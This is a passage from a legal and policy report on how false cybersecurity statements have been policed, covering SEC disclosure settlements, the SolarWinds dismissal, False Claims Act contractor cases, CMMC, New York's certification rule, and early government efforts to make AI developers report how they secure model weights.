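Three months after Engelmayer's ruling, the SEC announced settlements with four companies that the SolarWinds hackers had probably breached. The details below come from the agency's announcement, as reproduced in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024).

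| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described the risk of cyberattacks as hypothetical | Two break-ins in which hackers took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Hackers had accessed a "limited number" of its emails | They had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud file-sharing system |
| Check Point | $995,000 | It described break-ins and their risks in generic terms | The break-in it knew about |
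| Mimecast | $990,000 | It gave an account of the attack that minimized it | What kind of code the hackers took, and how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

The SEC alleged only negligence in these disclosures and charged no individual officers. The companies neither admitted nor denied its findings and together paid just under $7 million. The SEC also accused Unisys of deficient disclosure controls, the kind of claim that Engelmayer had just dismissed against SolarWinds.

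Unisys's alleged misstatement closely resembles Alphabet's, since both companies allegedly described something that had already happened as only a possibility. Check Point had found the Sunburst code on two servers. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), Check Point's investigation also found software that hackers typically use to explore networks and steal data. SolarWinds could say that it had not understood its early incidents, but on the SEC's account it would be much harder for Check Point to make that defence.

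Avaya's sentence about emails may have been accurate, but investors could easily have taken its partial list for a complete one. An AI developer would run the same risk if it announced that an intruder had taken "some internal files" without mentioning that they included model weights.

Two of the SEC's five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the agency of judging the companies in hindsight and faulting them for leaving out details that would not have mattered to investors. They warned that companies would protect themselves by filling their reports with trivial incidents, which would make the important ones harder to find. Their objection is strongest against the Mimecast settlement, which concerned how much detail the company gave about the attack. It is less persuasive for Unisys, because investors could reasonably want to know that hackers had already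 taken gigabytes of data.

Critics often said the SEC was punishing the victims of a crime. Sanjay Wadhwa, then its acting head of enforcement, replied that companies hit by an attack must not "further victimize their shareholders" with misleading accounts of it.

### The SEC drops the case

According to Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, observers saw the dissent as a sign of how SEC enforcement might change if Donald Trump won the presidency. Trump won two weeks after the dissent, and Uyeda became acting chairman in January 2025. In February the agency set up a unit for cybersecurity and emerging technologies, whose stated priorities included "fraudulent disclosure" about cybersecurity by public companies.

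The word "fraudulent" matters because fraud usually requires scienter. The SEC based its October 2024 settlements on negligence, so similar cases became less likely under the new priority. The priority would still cover an officer who knowingly signs a false statement.

In July 2025 SolarWinds, Brown and the SEC reported a settlement in principle, which still needed the commissioners' approval. Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025) noted that its terms were not yet known. The settlement never took effect, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC instead agreed to dismiss all the remaining claims. The defendants paid nothing, admitted nothing and gave up any claims against the SEC over the lawsuit. Brown, who was still SolarWinds' CISO, wrote that "we did nothing wrong" in a LinkedIn post quoted by American Banker.

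The SEC said in its notice of the dismissal, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), that it was acting "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case." It declined to comment further to Cybersecurity Dive.

The dismissal has two plausible explanations, and both may be right. Tannenbaum and colleagues see it as part of a wider retreat from disputes over the finer details of disclosure. They also report that the evidence had turned out better for SolarWinds than the SEC first alleged. For example, the agency had acknowledged that the company did enforce password complexity, assign access by role and test its software for vulnerabilities. Without a ruling, the dismissal is weak evidence about whether the Security Statement was true.

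### What the dismissal left standing

The SEC dismissed the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims against SolarWinds or Brown again. It can still use the same legal theories against other companies and security officers. These include its theory that accounting rules cover cybersecurity, although Engelmayer's opinion would make it harder to convince a judge.

The opinion still stands, but a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. The dismissal ended the case before any appeal, which could have overturned the ruling or made it binding law in several states. Other judges can adopt Engelmayer's reasoning if they find it persuasive. Investors can quote what he wrote about the Security Statement, and companies can quote his views on risk warnings and puffery. Tannenbaum and colleagues think another court could have reached a different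 result by viewing the same facts only slightly differently.

Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's top enforcement official has since said staff were looking for companies that fail to properly disclose their use of AI. That concerns how companies use AI, whereas a false claim about guarding model weights would fit better under the cybersecurity priority of February 2025.

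A company would be unwise to rely on the SEC's current restraint. The law firm Freshfields, which helped write the security officers' brief, thinks a major breach with serious losses for investors could lead to a case even under the present leadership. It also notes that the SEC has five years to bring securities fraud claims. The agency could therefore sue until December 2031 over a false statement made in December 2026, almost three years after the next president takes office.

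## Signed security certifications for government buyers and New York's financial regulator, 2017 to 2026

The Justice Department was bringing more cybersecurity cases while the SEC was retreating from them. Brenna Jenny, who oversees the department's False Claims Act enforcement, said in January 2026 that it had recovered $52 million from nine cybersecurity settlements in the previous year, according to McLean, a lawyer at Akin. That is less than one percent of the $6.8 billion the department reported for all False Claims Act cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Still, Mayer Brown (2026) counts fifteen cybersecurity settlements since the department began its campaign in October 2021, and more than half came in that fiscal year.

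These cases are easier to prove than the SEC's case over SolarWinds' web page. A government contractor has usually agreed to meet a numbered list of requirements, and has often confirmed in writing that it does, so an investigator can check each requirement.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army. It covers anyone who knowingly sends the federal government a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove specific intent to defraud.

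A company found liable pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the penalty was between $14,308 and $28,619. Suppose a software company sends an agency 20 invoices while secretly breaking the security terms of its contract, and the agency proves it lost $200,000 as a result. The company would owe $600,000 in triple damages and at least $286,160 in penalties on the 20 invoices. If the software worked and nobody stole any data, the agency might struggle to prove a loss, but the company would still owe the penalties.

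Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf, and most of the cybersecurity cases began that way. King & Spalding's *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Do Not Violate the Appointments* (2026) explains that the whistleblower files the complaint in secret, and the government has at least 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. A whistleblower who wins receives up to 30% of the money recovered.

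### When a broken requirement counts as fraud

Federal contracts contain hundreds of requirements, and few contractors meet every one. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court had to decide which violations amount to fraud. Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, had died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic. Her parents learned that many of the clinic's staff lacked the required qualifications or supervision. The clinic had nevertheless billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, using codes for particular services and job titles.

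The Court unanimously held that such a bill can be a misleading half-truth, even if it never expressly says the staff are qualified. A contractor can therefore be liable for a bill that describes what it delivered but does not disclose that the contractor violated an important requirement.

The violation must also be material, a test Justice Clarence Thomas called "demanding". The government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. Thomas imagined a contract for health services that required the contractor to use American-made staplers. A clinic with foreign staplers would breach the contract, but treating every bill it sent as fraud would be absurd.

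The best evidence of whether a requirement is material is how the government responds when it learns of a violation. The requirement is probably material if the government usually refuses to pay claims because of that violation. Paying a claim in full despite actually knowing about the violation is very strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

A written security certification helps the government by showing that it asked for the information and recording what the contractor said. Its value is limited because a defendant can still argue that nobody read the form or that officials would have paid anyway.

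### What the contractor believed at the time

Security standards also contain vague terms. For example, the standard that defence contractors follow requires them to assess their security controls "periodically". A contractor that checked its controls once in four years could argue that this met the requirement.

The Supreme Court greatly weakened that defence in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023). Two pharmacy chains had allegedly overcharged public health programmes by reporting their full retail prices as "usual and customary", although many customers paid less. A lower court had ruled for the chains because their reading of the phrase was objectively reasonable, whatever they had thought it meant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that liability depends on what the defendant knew and believed when it made the claim, not on an interpretation that someone could have held.

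Thomas compared the chains to a driver who passes a sign that reads "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver might not know from the sign alone what speed is reasonable, but would have a good idea if a police officer had said that anything over 50 miles an hour was too fast and the surrounding cars were all doing 48.

Under the ruling, an email in which the security chief admits "we don't meet this one" can show that the contractor knew its certification was false. A contractor that sincerely misread a requirement, without being reckless, did not act knowingly.

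### MORSECORP reports 104 and scores −142

Defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a standard with 110 security requirements, and they report a compliance score to the Defense Department. A contractor starts at 110 and loses five points for each unmet requirement if the gap could lead to a serious break-in or theft of defence information, three if the effect would be more confined, and one if it would be limited. The lowest possible score is −203.

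MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. It could have got that score by missing two requirements, one worth five points and the other worth one. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, which meant it had lost 252 of the 313 points a contractor can lose.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Defense Department's system. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued under the False Claims Act in January 2023, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The government subpoenaed the company that March, and MORSECORP corrected the score in June, eleven months after the consultant's warning.

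MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. Unusually, it also admitted the facts listed in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Besides the score, it admitted that it had used an outside email host without making sure that the host met federal security requirements, and that it had lacked proper written security plans for three years. None of the admitted facts involved a theft of data.

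The consultant's report greatly strengthened the evidence that MORSECORP knew its score was wrong. Someone at the company might have calculated the score of 104 carelessly but honestly, but after July 2022 the company could hardly claim to believe it. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first under the False Claims Act based on a contractor's failure to promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

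Unlike a remark in an old press release, a score in a government database stays in use, because officials keep consulting it when they award contracts. A contractor that learns its score is wrong and keeps billing the government therefore takes a growing risk.

### Other settlements, mostly without a breach

The table gives the government's allegations in six more settlements. The allegations vary in how direct the false statement was. Illumina and Georgia Tech allegedly made specific claims about their security, whereas several of the others allegedly sent bills knowing that they were violating the security terms.

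| Company and date | Amount | What was false, according to the government | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon, its parent RTX, and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | Bills on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts, although an internal development system lacked required protections | None alleged |
| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8 million | Claims that its gene-sequencing systems met recognized security standards | Irrelevant to the government's claims |
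| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | A security score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist | None, according to the university |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Bills on a defence contract, although one network did not meet NIST 800-171 | None alleged |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Bills to the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, although the companies knew that they had not met security requirements | None alleged |
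| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Bills to NASA and three federal departments, despite failures to meet security requirements | One in 2023, which the company is settling separately |

*ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (Smoak, 2026) calls the ILC settlement the largest of the recent cybersecurity cases. ILC had allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards since 2018. Its parent, Ingersoll Rand, told Starks (2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*) that it learned of the problem after buying ILC Dover in June 2024 and had fixed it by that October. If so, ILC could apparently have fixed the problem in a few months.

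The new owner still had to pay. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* describes an earlier case in which the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners and a contractor it owned, Aero Turbine, together paid $1.75 million to settle. Both received credit for reporting the violations themselves and cooperating.

Illumina's case concerned the security of a product it sold rather than of its own offices. According to GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses*, the government accused Illumina of falsely certifying compliance with standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Illumina admitted no liability. The government maintained that the company's claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the product's weaknesses.

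Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* reports that Johnson Controls agreed to pay the government $5 million over contract terms. That payment did not depend on anyone having lost data. The company is separately paying a similar amount, $5.475 million, to settle an ordinary breach class action over the 2023 incident, in which it notified about 579,000 people that their information might have been exposed (Levine, 2026, *Johnson Controls $5.475M Data Breach Settlement*).

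Georgia Tech's settlement is the weakest evidence that these cases are worth much. Two of its cybersecurity officials had accused it of fabricating scores, and the government joined their suit in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reports that the government also alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research had failed to run antivirus software. After three years of litigation, the university paid less than a million dollars, which Health Care Compliance Association's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) described as surprisingly small.

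Georgia Tech denied the allegations throughout. It had argued that the research was not confidential and that the government had said the research did not need the restrictions. The low figure may reflect the strength of that argument, but the parties did not explain how they reached the figure.

### Security chiefs as whistleblowers

Security officers had warned in the SolarWinds case that prosecutors would use their candid memos against them. In False Claims Act cases, the person suing is often the one who wrote such memos. Berich ran security at MORSECORP. Philip Root, who will receive $2.35 million from the ILC settlement, was ILC's director of cybersecurity. Brian Markus, who sued the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne in 2015, had been its senior director of cybersecurity. He said the company fired him after he refused to sign a statement that it complied.

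The whistleblowers in the MORSECORP, Illumina, Honeywell, ILC and Johnson Controls cases received between 17% and 20% of the settlements. A security chief pressed by an executive to sign a false certificate may therefore earn far more by refusing and finding a lawyer.

Paying insiders also addresses the main weakness of an attestation, that outsiders can't tell whether it is true. A whistleblower can notice, even without a breach, that the company reported a score of 104 when it should have reported −142. The obvious drawback is that someone who has a grievance or wants the reward can present a minor lapse as fraud, and a company may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of triple damages.

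### The indictment over a cloud platform

In December 2025 federal prosecutors criminally charged Danielle Hillmer over security paperwork. She had been a senior manager responsible for the security assessments of a cloud platform that her employer sold to federal agencies. Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identifies the employer as Accenture Federal Services. Hillmer is the only defendant named in the criminal case.

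A cloud service needs authorization under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) before it can hold federal agencies' information. The provider writes a security plan listing the protections it has in place, and an approved outside firm assesses them. The indictment alleges that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer gave assessors and officials false information to qualify the platform for FedRAMP's highest level and to get the Army to sponsor it for a separate Defense Department authorization.

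The security plans allegedly described protections as "fully implemented" when they were not. *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, lists disputed protections including login with physical security keys, access controls, and attack monitoring and response. A colleague allegedly warned Hillmer repeatedly, and an outside firm told her that the company had not properly implemented more than 100 controls and other requirements. Prosecutors also say she told others to hide the system's true state during tests and demonstrations.

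Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major fraud against the United States and two of obstructing a federal audit. The maximum sentences are 20 years for wire fraud, 10 years for major fraud and five years for obstruction, according to the Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025).

The obstruction charges apply the approach of the Uber case, which involved an open investigation, to routine checks that every provider must undergo. The assessors work for private firms that cloud providers normally hire, so Hillmer's lawyers may question whether the assessors count as federal auditors. The law covers people who audit "for or on behalf of the United States", which could plausibly include them.

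Hillmer asked the court to make prosecutors list every statement they consider false. Judge Loren AliKhan refused after a hearing in April 2026, because Hillmer could prepare a defence from the indictment, the documents already handed over and a letter from prosecutors. The letter narrowed the main allegations to five groups of controls, but Hillmer's lawyers objected that these groups contained about 67 separate controls. The judge has not decided whether any statement was false or whether Hillmer knew it was, and Hillmer is presumed innocent.

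### Lies that win a contract

In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that giving the victim what it paid for is no defence to wire fraud if the defendant told a material lie to obtain money or property. A contractor accused of lying to the government about security therefore cannot defeat a wire fraud charge merely by showing that its payroll system or rocket engines worked and that nobody stole anything.

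Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a painting company that won contracts to repair a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required the company to buy some supplies from a business owned by disadvantaged people. The company promised to do so, but the business it named only passed along paperwork and collected a fee. The painting was satisfactory, so Kousisis argued that the state had lost nothing.

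Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the fraud was complete when the company used a lie to get the state's money. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Kousisis meant to cause a financial loss. All nine justices agreed that his conviction should stand, although some wrote separately about how far the principle goes. Justice Thomas doubted that the promise about suppliers was material, but Kousisis had not raised that point before the Court.

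After *Kousisis*, whether a false security certification is wire fraud depends mostly on whether the lie was material. A contractor that wins a contract by lying about who can open its customers' files can commit wire fraud even if it delivers a perfect product. A lie about the brand of its office firewall probably would not be material unless the buyer had some reason to care.

### The Defense Department's annual affirmations

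The scores that MORSECORP and Georgia Tech reported came from self-assessments, with little independent checking. The Defense Department has since built a stricter system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts on 10 November 2025.

CMMC has three levels, depending on the information a contractor handles. Level 1 consists of 15 basic requirements, which the contractor assesses itself each year. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in NIST 800-171, assessed every three years by the contractor or, for more sensitive work, an outside firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for protecting against advanced attackers, and government staff assess compliance. (These levels are unrelated to RAND's.) The department is scheduled to require outside assessments more widely from 10 November 2026 and to apply CMMC to all applicable contracts from November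 2028.

At every level, a senior "affirming official" must state each year, including the years between assessments, that the company has met the requirements and will continue to meet them. The promise of future compliance is harder to prove fraudulent than the factual statement that the company has met the requirements.

A contractor that does not fully comply with level 2 may still get a conditional status if it scores at least 88 out of 110 and its gaps are not among the most serious ones. It then has 180 days to fix them. This is sensible because officers would have a strong reason to lie if only full compliance were accepted.

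A company that makes a false affirmation can lose its CMMC status and therefore its eligibility for contracts. The false affirmation can also support a False Claims Act case over the bills the company submits afterward. The annual signature makes such a case simpler than the one against MORSECORP, since the company can't so easily say that it forgot about an old score.

### The software form that became optional

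The SolarWinds attack also led the government to ask its software suppliers for signed security attestations. President Joe Biden ordered stricter requirements for federal software in May 2021, and the government published a standard form, the Secure Software Development Attestation Form, in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form before agencies could use the software.

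The signer confirmed, among other things, that the company built its software in a protected environment, used multi-factor authentication there, encrypted sensitive data and checked for vulnerabilities. A supplier that could not confirm one of the practices had to explain the gap and provide a plan to fix it. The form warned that a wilfully false answer could violate section 1001, the general law against false statements to the government.

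Biden tried to strengthen the system in January 2025 by requiring suppliers to submit evidence with the form. President Donald Trump canceled that plan in June. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew the general requirement, calling it unproven and burdensome. Each agency can now decide whether to ask for the form.

The critics' objection was reasonable, because thousands of suppliers could sign the form without anyone checking their answers. But the government dropped the signature requirement before it had much chance to learn whether the threat of prosecution made the forms reliable. Forms signed before 2026 can still lead to lawsuits, since the government or a whistleblower generally has at least six years to bring a False Claims Act case.

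### New York's two signatures

New York's Department of Financial Services requires signed cybersecurity certifications from the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses, whether or not they sell to the government. The regulation, known as Part 500, took effect in March 2017. Unlike the SEC's disclosure rules, it sets minimum protections, including multi-factor authentication, and requires each company to certify annually that it complies.

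Originally, one senior officer or the board could sign the filing. Since April 2024, the company's highest-ranking executive and its CISO have both had to sign. They must either certify that the company "materially complied" with the regulation during the previous year, or acknowledge that it did not, identify the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The company must keep the supporting records for five years.

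The regulator has fined several companies whose certificates were wrong. These cases concern the earlier version of the certificate.

| Company | Year of settlement | Fine | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | 2021 | $1.5 million | It did not properly investigate or report a break-in to an employee's email, then certified that it complied |
| National Securities | 2021 | $3 million | It certified compliance for 2019 without having multi-factor authentication fully in place, and had several breaches |
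| Carnival | 2022 | $5 million | It certified compliance for 2018 to 2020 despite lacking required protections, and had four security incidents |
| EyeMed | 2022 | $4.5 million | Employees shared a weakly protected email account, which an intruder entered, although the company had certified that it complied |

(Carnival, the cruise company, came under the regulation because it was licensed to sell insurance.)

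All four companies had suffered breaches, unlike most of the defence contractors. New York doesn't pay insiders to report violations of Part 500, so the regulator often learns that a certificate was false only after an attack. Inspections can help, as when the regulator discovered the mortgage company's unreported breach during a routine examination.

Each fine covered both the poor security and the false certificate, so the amounts do not show how much was for the certificate alone. The companies, not the officers who had signed, paid the fines. The second signature may therefore matter mainly inside the company, where a CISO can refuse to sign and the chief executive cannot easily claim ignorance.

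### Where these cases fail

A contractor's best defence is often that the government knew about the violation. Under *Escobar*, if the government pays with full knowledge of a violation, that suggests it was not material. Openly telling officials about the problem also makes it harder to show that the contractor knowingly deceived them. But the disclosure has to be reasonably complete. Although Aerojet had told the government that it did not fully comply with the security rules, a federal judge in California let Markus's case continue in 2019 because officials might still have cared how far short the company fell. Aerojet settled for $9 million during the trial in 2022.

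Whistleblower suits face a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a case brought by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, ruling that only properly appointed officers may enforce the law for the United States. The Eleventh Circuit unanimously reversed the dismissal on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers are not officers, because each one's role is personal and ends with the case.

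That ruling settled only one of the defendants' arguments. The trial judge must now consider whether these suits take too much power from the president, who cannot fully supervise them. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question. If whistleblowers lost, the Justice Department could still sue under the Act, but it would have to find the false certificates itself, and insiders would have much less reason to report them.

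The False Claims Act also requires a claim for government money. It therefore does not apply to AI developers with no government customers, or to false security statements made to private customers or investors. When a developer sells its model to a federal agency, the security terms in the contract may protect only the agency's data. A lie about who can copy the model weights would then support a case only if the security of the weights was material to the agency's decision to pay.

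## The first attempts to make AI developers report security before training, 2023 to 2025

Until 2023, an AI developer with no government customers had little reason to tell any official how it protected its model weights. The White House then asked the leading developers to promise to protect their weights, and later ordered them to report how they did so. California's legislature went further and passed a bill that would have required security measures before training began, but the governor vetoed it.

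### The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Nine more joined over the following year. The companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff, to limit access to people whose jobs required it, and to keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from several countries also promised to invest in safeguards for their weights.

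Nobody had to certify that a company was keeping these promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret defences could have scored zero, so the scores are better evidence of disclosure than of security.

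The best argument that a company could be liable for deception if it broke its promise comes from the history of privacy policies. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) describes how the FTC made privacy promises enforceable, including the many that companies had made voluntarily, by treating broken ones as deceptive. The same reasoning could apply to a promise about model weights that a company advertises to its customers.

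The main difficulty in suing over the commitments is their wording. A company can keep a promise to "invest" in security by spending almost any amount, and specialists can disagree about what is "appropriately secure". The promise to limit access is much more specific. It resembles SolarWinds' statement that it gave people only the access they needed, and Judge Engelmayer allowed the SEC's case over that statement to proceed. But fraud would be harder to prove against the AI developers, because they only said what they would do, while SolarWinds described what it was already doing. The FTC, which does not have to prove intent, brought no case over the commitments in 2023 or 2024.

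Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bill, warned in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's survey

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, as published by the White House, required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing or planning to develop very capable models with possible military or other dangerous uses. Until the department set its own threshold, the reporting requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and smaller models trained mainly on biological data.

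The companies had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process and the weights. They also had to report who owned and possessed the weights, and the results of certain safety tests. Because the order covered planned as well as current training, it could require a company to describe its security before a model existed.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that lets the government demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study whether American industry can support national defence. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the Commerce Department argued that defence manufacturers would need advanced AI, so officials had to know which models were "secure enough to be integrated into products". Critics thought this stretched a law meant for military supplies, but no court ruled on the question.

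Under the Act, wilfully refusing to provide required information can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. Lying would have been riskier than refusing, since a false statement to the government can bring up to five years in prison under section 1001. The department's stated reason for asking would have helped a prosecutor prove that a lie was material. If officials were deciding which models to trust in military equipment, a lie about who could copy or alter the weights could plausibly have affected their decision.

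On 26 January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department had to keep the answers confidential, so the public does not know what any company said about its weights. Confidentiality kept the details from thieves, but it also prevented customers and investors from relying on the answers, and an employee who knew about a security gap might never learn that the company had denied it.

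### The quarterly reports that never began

In September 2024 the department proposed to replace the single survey with quarterly reports, in which a company would have to list any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, including some about the security of the training process and the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

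The deadlines allowed a developer to start training before it had to answer the department's questions. Suppose a developer reported on 15 April that it would start a run on 1 May. If the department sent its questions on 20 April, the answers would be due on 20 May, almost three weeks into the run. If the developer instead decided on the run on 20 April, it would not have to report the run until 15 July.

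The developer also would not have needed permission to start training. The proposal set no minimum level of security, so a truthful description of terrible security would have satisfied it. The department left the form of the answers to later instructions, and the proposed text did not require a named officer to sign them. Section 1001 would still have covered knowingly false answers, which made the proposal considerably stronger than the voluntary commitments.

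The department had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's 2026 order on advanced models expands voluntary oversight but does not introduce licensing.

The revocation ended the reporting duty but did not excuse lies already told. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge under section 1001, so a knowingly false survey answer from February 2024 could lead to charges until February 2029.

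### What California's drafts required

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the bill required developers to have reasonable protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. It also required them to adopt a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's Attorney General.

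The bill also required signed certificates, and these requirements changed substantially between drafts. Under the California Legislature's draft of 8 April, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying that its planned model would not have, or come close to having, certain dangerous abilities. Other developers had to certify their compliance each year. Both kinds of certificate went to a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a later April draft, extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certificate.

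| Version | What the developer had to certify | When | Perjury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | That the planned model qualified for the exemption | Before training | Yes |
| | Otherwise, compliance with the bill | Every year | No |
| 5 June | That the planned model qualified for the exemption, under a looser test | Before training | Yes |
| | Otherwise, compliance with the bill | Every year | Yes |
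| 3 July | Compliance with the bill; no exemption | Within 30 days of release, then every year | Yes |
| Final, August | Compliance with the bill; no exemption | Within 30 days of release or of first use beyond training and testing, then every year | No |

In every version, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate.

None of these versions required developers to submit a sworn statement about their security before training began. The early certificate covered the model's expected capabilities, and developers that qualified for the exemption did not have to adopt the bill's security measures. Developers of more dangerous models had to put security in place before training but certified it later. Under the final version, a developer that started training on 1 March and first used or released the model on 1 December had to submit its first statement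 by 31 December.

That delay would have left the weights exposed for ten months if the security was poor. But it would have given a prosecutor one advantage, because the officer would have been describing protections that either had or had not existed, whereas an attestation signed before training is partly a promise about future protections.

Forty exemptions from a physical-key rule would have made such a certificate false if the developer's protocol said that everyone with access used a physical key. The bill required the developer to follow its protocol as written, and to write it precisely enough for an outsider to check. An officer who knew about the exemptions and still certified compliance would have been lying. The bill also required protections "appropriate in light of the risks", but experts could argue about whether forty exemptions were appropriate.

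### The fight over perjury

Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. The startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because perjury requires a knowing lie. He wrote that honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harm caused by a model were not perjury.

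Wiener was right about the law, but the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had a better argument than Y Combinator's. In a letter that August, a16z (2024) accepted that perjury required wilfulness but objected to what officers had to swear to. The July draft made them assess how much harm a model might reasonably cause and whether their safety protocol might fail to prevent it. Officers would have to guess which risks a prosecutor might later think they had left out. Their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative.

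This argument is much weaker for security. An officer does not have to predict anything to say whether forty people can open the weights without a key. The legislature could have kept the penalty of perjury for such facts and removed it for predictions, but it dropped the penalty entirely. The firm also complained that developers would have to swear to risks before their products went on sale, but by July the bill required a certificate only after release.

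Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed with Wiener about what perjury meant but suggested that removing the perjury clause might not matter much. Prosecutors rarely charge perjury, and convictions are even rarer because intent is hard to prove. The threat of prosecution mostly encourages people to be truthful. Brookings also reported a fear that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause, which is a fair concern even if convictions are rare.

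### What replaced the perjury clause

The August amendments turned the certificate into a "statement of compliance" that would go to the Attorney General. They also removed the planned Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill would now create no new criminal liability and would rely on existing law about false documents submitted to public agencies. Brookings describes the replacement as California's standard civil liability for such lies.

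Another amendment probably weakened the bill more. The July draft had allowed civil penalties for any violation from 2026 onward, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The final bill allowed these penalties only if a violation caused harm, such as injury or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. If an officer had lied about the forty exemptions and nobody had exploited them, the developer would probably have escaped the penalty, though the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

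Brookings says that Anthropic requested this change, and that the change significantly reduced the protection the bill offered. But the final bill also moved the start of annual independent audits from 2028 up to 2026. An auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important could face a civil penalty even if no harm followed. The bill also protected employees who reported violations but, unlike the False Claims Act, offered them no share of the money recovered.

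### The wider argument and the veto

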